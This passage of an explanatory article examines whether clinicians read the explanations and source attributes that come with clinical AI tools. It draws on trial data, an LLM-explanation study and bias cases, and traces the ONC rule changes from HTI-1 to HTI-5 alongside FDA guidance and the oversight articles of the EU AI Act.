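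The trial tested the icon and the explanation together, so it cannot separate their effects. If the 2,572 logged launches cover the whole trial, staff opened the explanation in fewer than 8% of stays. It could still have helped prevent deaths, because staff may have opened it mostly for the patients in greatest danger. At the usual-care death rate, the intervention group would have had about 314 deaths, 133 more than it did, and a few thousand launches would be enough to include 133 patients. It is equally possible that staff went to the bedside each time because of the icon's colour alone.

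A trial could separate the two by giving some units the icon alone and others the icon with the explanation, but deaths would be an impractical outcome. Suppose the explanation lowered the risk of death by a further 5%. The standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting such an effect is

deaths needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 0.95)² ≈ 12,000

The whole CONCERN trial had 446, and randomising units instead of patients would raise the number required. Researchers would do better to measure an outcome that the explanation could affect more directly, such as how soon a doctor examined the patient after the icon changed colour.

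### Explanations that made wrong advice more convincing

Reading an explanation can also make a decision worse. In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study in which primary care physicians and people without medical training diagnosed skin conditions from images. Some got only an AI's answer, some also got an explanation written by a large language model, and others saw example images of similar conditions.

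Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a trade-press account, gives the main results. When the AI was right, written explanations improved lay participants' accuracy by 13.4%, more than the answer alone or example images did. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the answer alone. Explanations also tended to make lay participants more confident, whether or not the AI was right.

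These participants would have been safer leaving the wrong explanations unread, but they could not know in advance which ones were wrong. Whether explanations help such readers overall depends on how often the AI is right. If the figures are percentage points, an explanation lowers performance by 6.5 points more than the answer alone when the AI is wrong. If it raised performance by 3 points over the answer alone when the AI was right (an invented figure), the AI would have to be right more than 68% of the time for explanations to help overall.

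The physicians resisted wrong explanations better. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the answer alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they had explanations. That could help in a clinic, since a doctor who knows a diagnosis is uncertain can order a test or ask a colleague.

The lay results appear to be the opposite of those in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where a highlighted path helped people reject wrong answers. The likely reason is that an explanation protects people from bad advice only if they can check it against something. Anyone can see when a path runs through a wall. The skin explanations gave plausible accounts of ambiguous features, and a person without training can't tell whether a border really is irregular in the way the text describes.

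### Errors that reading could have caught

The opposing argument is that users who don't read the reasons for wrong advice leave it unchecked. For instance, a doctor using the COVID-19 model in New York who never looked at the factors behind its prediction might have kept a patient in hospital because of a mask the patient wore for long-standing sleep apnoea.

Leaving an explanation unread can let an error through only if the tool is wrong, the explanation would expose the error, and the clinician has not already noticed it. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 scores and 100 are wrong. The explanation would expose the error in 40 of those, but in 30 of the 40 the clinician already knows from examining the patient. That leaves ten scores for which reading the explanation could prevent a mistake. If clinicians open 5% of explanations, without regard to which scores are wrong, they will catch on average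 0.5 of those ten errors.

The skin study suggests that the benefit would be smaller than that. In the other 60 wrong cases, the explanation looks sound. If those explanations persuaded clinicians to follow ten wrong scores they would otherwise have rejected, reading every explanation would cause as many mistakes as it prevented. All these numbers are invented, and the balance would differ between tools.

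Not reading the reasons can also lead people to reject good advice. For example, a prescriber who doesn't open the CONCERN screen may dismiss a yellow icon because the patient's vital signs are normal.

Harm of either kind is difficult to demonstrate from hospital records. Comparing patients whose explanations staff opened with those whose explanations they didn't would mislead, because staff are more likely to open an explanation when a patient worries them. Opened explanations could therefore be associated with more deaths even if reading them saved lives. The Penda trial of outcomes comes closer to showing harm, since its expert panel judged many responses to red alerts unjustified. But clinicians had to view those alerts before continuing, and the panel judged what they did afterwards, so the trial did not establish that anyone acted wrongly because they hadn't read a reason.

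### Readers away from the bedside

Some faults in a tool can't be seen in the explanation it gives for any single patient. The California Department of Justice (2026) cites a 2019 study in *Science* of an algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used healthcare costs as a proxy for medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the tool underestimated how ill they were.

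A panel listing the factors behind one patient's score might have shown past spending and a few diagnoses, all accurate. To find the fault, someone had to ask what the model was predicting and compare its results across groups. A hospital committee deciding whether to buy the tool can do that, but a doctor with patients waiting can't. The same letter describes a University of California San Francisco model that predicted missed appointments so that clinics could double-book those slots. It double-booked poorer and marginalised patients more often. The staff making the bookings would have seen one appointment at a time, so the pattern would have been hard for them to notice.

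Auditors can use information about a tool to decide which groups of patients to check, and trainers can use it to warn staff about cases the tool handles badly. According to AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, organisations can use facts about how a predictive tool was built to judge whether it is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. One careful reading before purchase could affect every patient the tool later scores, yet it would barely change the open rate, the share of potential readers who open the information. If ten committee members at a hospital read it and the 2,000 clinicians there never do, the open rate is only 0.5%.

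In February 2026, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), which represents more than 6,000 specialists in health information, told the US government in its *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* that transparency is generally meant to support evaluation by health systems, "rather than point-of-care decision-making by individual clinicians". Hospitals can then use what they learn to guide their staff.

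AMIA also reported that its physician members had repeatedly said they would not trust an AI tool unless they could at least find out how its developers had trained it. Physicians "may not always access the information", AMIA wrote, but they would be more likely to distrust the advice if the information were missing.

Someone who rarely reads the details can still reasonably trust a system that provides them. A doctor may trust a drug reference partly because other people can check its citations and complain about errors. A developer who has to publish the limits of its training data may also be more careful about them.

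But the argument holds only if somebody checks the page. If nobody ever opened it, a false statement there would reassure people as much as a true one, and their trust would be misplaced. AMIA's evidence is also about what physicians say they would do, since it cites an American Medical Association survey in which 78% of physicians rated clear explanations of AI decisions as useful. The eye-tracking study of intensive care physicians found that people's ratings of explanations need not match how much they look at them.

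### The rule that made source attributes available

AMIA was defending a requirement that was about a year old. In January 2024, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health record software in the United States, published a rule known as HTI-1. The rule required certified software to give users "source attributes", facts about how the makers of a decision-support tool had built and tested it. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to earn some Medicare payments and avoid reductions in others.

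Disclosure requirements for decision support are older than AI tools. ONC's 2012 requirements already included displaying a source or citation, according to the Federal Register (2025). HTI-1 extended the list to include the developer's contact details, who funded the technical work and the value the tool produces as output, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds the intended use, uses for which the tool is unsuitable, and descriptions of the training and test data. DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* says that AI products supplied by health record vendors had to disclose 31 attributes from January 2025. DIHI is the Duke group whose label for Sepsis Watch the rule cited. People in the field call such a list a model card.

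Unlike an explanation panel, source attributes describe the tool rather than the patient. They stay the same from case to case, so a second reading seldom tells the user anything new. A doctor who reads all 31 attributes on the first day and then uses the tool 500 times has an open rate of 0.2%, despite having read them all.

The rule also let developers avoid displaying the attributes directly. HIMSS lists the permitted routes as "direct display, drill down, or link out", and the last two take at least one click. A developer could therefore comply by putting an attribute behind a link in a corner of the screen, where it could go as unnoticed as the explanation panel in Epic's sepsis module.

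In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (December 2024), ONC advised clinicians to tell their leadership and software developers, "show me the source attributes!" A year later, ONC proposed removing the source-attribute requirement.

### Missing evidence of use

The HTI-5 proposal appeared on 29 December 2025. It would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven, and these changes would have eliminated the AI model cards. As quoted in the California attorney general's reply, the disputed passage (Federal Register, page 60,987) states that most clinicians "lack the time or technical background" to use source attributes. It also says there was "no publicly available evidence indicating a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified one.

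The first statement is a claim about clinicians, and much of the evidence on time pressure makes it plausible. The second is only that public evidence is missing. Evidence of non-use would be a count, such as a hospital log with no openings in a year when 400 clinicians had access to the attributes.

How much the lack of public evidence reveals depends on how likely such evidence would have been if people were using the attributes. Suppose we start undecided, at 50%, on whether use is common. If common use had only a 10% chance of producing a public report within a year, the absence of one barely matters:

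(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

If common use had an 80% chance of producing a report, the same calculation gives about 17%. The lower chance seems more realistic here because hospitals and vendors hold the access logs and have little reason to publish them. The requirement had also been in effect for less than a year when ONC published the proposal, which left little time to collect data and write it up.

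AMIA raised similar objections. It asked how ONC had searched the literature and what monitoring it had used. ONC had also pointed to a lack of public evidence that the requirements improved patient care, for instance by exposing deficient algorithms or prompting hospitals to test tools locally. AMIA agreed there was too little evidence to judge the requirements' effectiveness, but concluded that ONC should wait for more. It argued that developers had already paid for most of the compliance work, so removing the requirements would mainly save maintenance costs.

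The attorney general answered with findings from an inquiry into California hospitals. Many hospitals said they relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how the models worked, because vendors treated the information as proprietary. Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether that reduced bias. Providers had also told the department that they valued clear information from vendors.

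These findings show a need for the information, but not that staff used the attributes. The inquiry began in August 2022, more than two years before developers had to comply with HTI-1, so hospitals' early answers can't show whether they used what the rule later provided. The letter also cites the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents to its March 2025 survey rated transparency as important, and 36 health systems had adopted the coalition's model cards. Adoption is better evidence of institutional interest than survey answers, but it doesn't show how many people read the cards.

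The attorney general's more practical reply was that ONC should improve the cards if providers found them hard to use. A hospital committee may struggle with 31 attributes because the entries are vague. Removing the requirement would not help the committee, but a short statement of where the model fails could.

According to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, the American Hospital Association also asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion as it was, and the proposed rule received more than 6,400 public comments.

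### The rule in December 2026

ONC published the final version on 28 October 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. ONC removed 14 criteria from the certification programme instead of the 34 it had proposed, but it still removed the source attributes.

The final rule removes all source-attribute requirements, both for predictive tools and for tools based on published evidence, as The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) explains. Certified software will therefore no longer have to provide the citation behind an ordinary evidence-based reminder, a requirement that dates from 2012. The rule also ends developers' duty to carry out risk management for predictive tools.

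These changes take effect on 28 December 2026, and the requirements formally remain in force until then. Developers may keep the attributes in their products afterwards. A hospital that wants to be sure of getting them will have to require them in its contract, which is easier for a large health system than for a small rural clinic.

ONC's reasoning also changed. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, ONC relied on reports from developers that most clinical users did not engage with the attributes. These reports are closer to evidence of non-use than the earlier remark about missing public evidence, because developers may hold access logs. How strong they are depends on whether the developers counted openings or gave an impression. Developers also had an interest in reporting low use, since the rule saves them money. The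 government estimates the savings from the whole rule at more than $1.5 billion.

Even accurate counts would be only partial evidence, because "most clinical users" leaves out the committee members and auditors for whom AMIA said the information was mainly intended. If the attributes were always more useful before purchase than during a consultation, low use by clinicians would be expected even when the requirement was working well.

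Hospital and clinician groups objected that the change shifts the work of vetting AI onto healthcare providers, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in its next round of rules, HTI-6.

### Rules that depend on time to review

Under a 2016 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not treat certain decision support software for health professionals as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on it.

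In guidance issued in September 2022, the FDA decided that software for time-critical decisions does not qualify for this exclusion from device regulation, because a professional making such a decision is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the advice. One of its examples of a device was software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and raises an alarm. Under this approach, adding an explanation panel to a sepsis alarm would not have been enough to exempt it from FDA regulation.

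The guidance accounts for time pressure, but it concerns how a tool is meant to work. A tool for unhurried decisions can meet the condition if its users can review the reasons, even if they never do. The research on habit and repeated alerts suggests that people often leave reasons unread even when they have the few seconds needed to read them.

The FDA revised the guidance in 2026. AMIA said the new version narrowed the agency's oversight in some areas by moving more software outside its remit, and argued that this made ONC's transparency requirements more important. ONC removed those requirements later that year.

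For high-risk systems, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies on both information and human supervision. Article 13 requires these systems to come with instructions and to be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output and decide to disregard it. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

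These articles assume that somebody reads the instructions and that the overseer can understand an output when it matters. They don't require the overseer to open an explanation for every case. A hospital could train its doctors well, give them a clear panel and the authority to reject a score, and still find that they seldom open the panel on a busy ward. Whether the oversight worked would then depend on how often the doctors caught the tool's mistakes.
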